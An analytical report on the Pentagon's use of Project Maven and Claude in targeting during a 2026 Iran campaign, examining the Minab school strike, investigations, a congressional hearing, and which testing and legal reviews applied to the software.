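No operational test, accreditation or responsible-AI assessment of Claude within Maven is publicly known. Existing rules may not have required much review. NGA's scheme covers vision models, and the Pentagon's manual on testing AI excludes generative models, which leaves only the general rules on operational testing. Someone must have approved Claude for the classified network, but that approval mainly concerns security rather than how well the model performs tasks such as summarising files. Anthropic,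 Palantir and the Pentagon may all have run unpublished tests.

The Barrier Removal Board probably does not explain the gap. Hegseth ordered the board created more than a year after the partnership was announced, so it could have waived tests of later versions but probably not of the first one. GAO recommended in 2026 that the Pentagon require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically, and the department agreed. Until it does, the team that adds the next model to Maven may have to relearn what the previous team already knew.

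### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

According to CSIS, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, put the air campaign's total at "13,000 targets in 38 days", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is an average of 342 a day, or one every 4.2 minutes, and about 324 a day without the first day.

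It would be wrong to conclude that someone had 4.2 minutes to check each target. Many people can check different targets at once, and analysts may have examined a site months before the war. Some accounts also call the 13,000 strikes instead of targets, and one target may need several strikes. The time available for each target on the day is

(people checking × hours each works) / targets

Central Command has not published how many people checked targets. The staff numbers in this table are invented, with each person working 12 hours a day.

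| People checking | Time per target at 342 a day | Time per target at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 200 | 7 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 | 70 hours | 24 hours |

A cell as small as the one in the exercises would have been under heavy pressure on the first day unless most of the checking was already done. But even a long check can be inadequate if it is out of date. A site that analysts studied for ten hours in 2012 and never looked at again would raise the average checking time, although nobody would know what was there in 2026.

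Faster software can also give people more time to analyse each target. Cukor told an interviewer that before Maven, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work on a target included 1.8 minutes of analysis. If Maven collects all the data and the unit works ten times faster, each target gets six minutes of analysis, more than three times as much as before.

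The next increase in speed would reverse this. According to CSIS, an anonymous NGA official said language models make targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. At 50 times the old speed, the same person has 1.2 minutes per target. The result depends on whether commanders use the saved time to check targets or to strike more of them. By July 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that its list of targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). This suggests commanders used much of the saved time for more strikes.

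Classified use of Maven rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. CSIS's figures imply roughly 80,000 users, or about 250,000 tokens per user, the length of two novels. People cannot have checked more than a small part of that text. Most of it may have been harmless, such as old reports that the model searched for a name.

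Speed also protected American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time it took to get threat information to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. A warning about a missile launcher that arrives 20 minutes late may not save the pilot, while a wrong warning might only waste fuel. The case for accepting errors is therefore stronger in this use than in choosing buildings to bomb.

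### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. The school had a website and was active on social media. The missile struck in the first hours of the war, as parents hurried to take their children home.

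Counts of the dead differ. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. A United Nations mission counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

On 7 March President Trump told reporters, without offering evidence, that Iran was responsible. The next day, according to ProPublica, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. By 11 March the New York Times was reporting that the military's own inquiry pointed to US responsibility.

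### What officials say went wrong

Most explanations come from anonymous officials, often passed on by a second news outlet. They fall into four groups, which could all be partly true.

**Outdated intelligence** is the explanation with the most support. The US military believed the site was part of the naval base, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been identified as a factory and was an approved target. Another said there was an arms depot in the area but did not know whether officials had confused it with the school. The dates of the wall also fit this explanation, because a record made before it was built would have shown the school inside a military compound.

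Years before the strike, an analyst noticed changes at the site and wrote a note that was later missed, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Investigators also found that military systems did not share information. Other reports refer to ignored warnings. The difference is important because an officer who never received a note made a different mistake from one who read it and went ahead.

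Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause of the school strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people working from old information. Comparing new satellite images with old ones would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI among the causes that officials have given to the press. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. That is compatible with human error, because if analysts had wrongly listed the building as military years earlier, Maven could have recommended it from that list, and a tired officer could have trusted the recommendation because it looked complete.

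Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the accounts of an outdated record partly support it, since software can work as designed and still pass on a wrong entry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). His not knowing is plausible, because Claude runs on networks that Anthropic cannot see. The company best placed to recognise a fault in Claude may therefore lack the records needed to look for one.

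### The Pentagon's investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. An independent investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. Its findings went to Central Command in April, according to the CNN report. An official attributed the delay since then to the need for further study, saying the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

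That reason is plausible, but the Pentagon was also slow to begin part of the further study, an intelligence review connected with the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them on 26 November.

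On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. The investigators could probably answer this question from the system's records. In October, the UN mission reported grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The same month, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was an informed guess, not evidence about this strike.

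### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members, held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses said software can influence a decision to strike while a person remains formally responsible. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether someone supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. She also said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

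In May, Stanley responded to such concerns by saying that people and machines should check each other because both make mistakes alone. He also emphasised that his office was diligently testing its algorithms. His answer is compatible with the concerns, because a person can check software well when they have time and a separate source of information. Israeli officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender reportedly had neither. The Pentagon could show that its staff were better able to check Maven by publishing how often they rejected its suggestions.

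### Whether anyone skipped a required review

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and Maven is not one. Maven recommends a target, and a person orders the strike. The missile that flew to Minab was a Tomahawk, a type the Navy has used for decades. The table shows how the main American checks apply to Maven.

| Check | Did the rules require it? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | No | Maven was exempt. |
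| Legal review of new weapons | Probably not, though lawyers disagree about targeting software | No review is known. |
| Operational testing | It depends on how the Pentagon classed the purchase. | Exercises took place, but no test report is public. |
| Special procedures for testing AI | Probably for vision models, but not for Claude | No results are public. |
| The five AI principles | Yes, as Pentagon policy | NGA has schemes for training and accreditation, but no completed assessment is public. |

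No public evidence shows that anyone waived, shortened or ignored a required review of Maven. The best-supported explanation for the lack of a weapons review is that Maven was exempt. For testing and the AI principles, too little is public to tell whether checks took place in secret or never happened. The Pentagon's oversight office for responsible AI was poorly placed to notice a missing check, because most of its posts were empty in the month the war began, according to GAO findings that Oliverio reported.

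The exemption has a reasonable basis, since lawyers would otherwise have to review every program that informs a strike, including weather forecasting software and spreadsheets. But it also excludes software that plays a large part in choosing targets. Three senior officials must twice approve a drone that picks one howitzer by itself, but they do not have to approve a program that helps choose 1,000 targets in a day, because a person launches each strike. The CSIS proposal to treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon would close this gap but require many more reviews. A narrower rule could cover only software that ranks or recommends targets.

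### Three kinds of failure

On the available evidence, the Minab strike was first a failure to keep data up to date. An analyst had noticed changes, and if the wall went up by 2016, the military had ten years to correct its record. The failure began before Claude existed and possibly before Project Maven did. Testing a vision model on thousands of tanks would not have revealed the outdated record.

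The second failure was in checking targets during operations. Someone could have compared recent images or searched for the school's name online. The law of war requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target, whether or not the software was reviewed. If an officer knew of the warning and approved the strike anyway, that officer ignored a required check. If the warning never appeared on the screen, the people who built and connected the systems are more at fault.

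Speed made this failure more dangerous. Within a week, evidence was emerging that old intelligence had contributed to the strike. At the campaign's average rate, US forces attacked about 2,400 more targets in that week, some of which may have come from equally old records. At a tenth of that rate, they would have attacked about 240, and commanders would have had more time to recheck the remaining targets.

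A failure of review before use is the hardest of the three failures to establish, but a good operational test might have exposed the other two. Testers could have taken 300 old records of military sites that had since become schools, clinics or homes, mixed them with valid targets, and asked an ordinary targeting cell to work through the list at wartime speed. If the cell had approved none of the 300 old sites, its error rate on such sites would probably have been below 1%. If it had approved 40, the Pentagon would have learned before the war that its systems did not pass on analysts' notes. No public rule required this test, and it is not known whether anyone ran one like it.

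Testers can also measure only the protections that buyers ask for. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features to prevent such harm because they rarely request them. For Maven, one feature could be a warning on any target whose record nobody had reviewed in the past year. The warning would have added a few minutes for each flagged target, and it might have flagged the Minab record.
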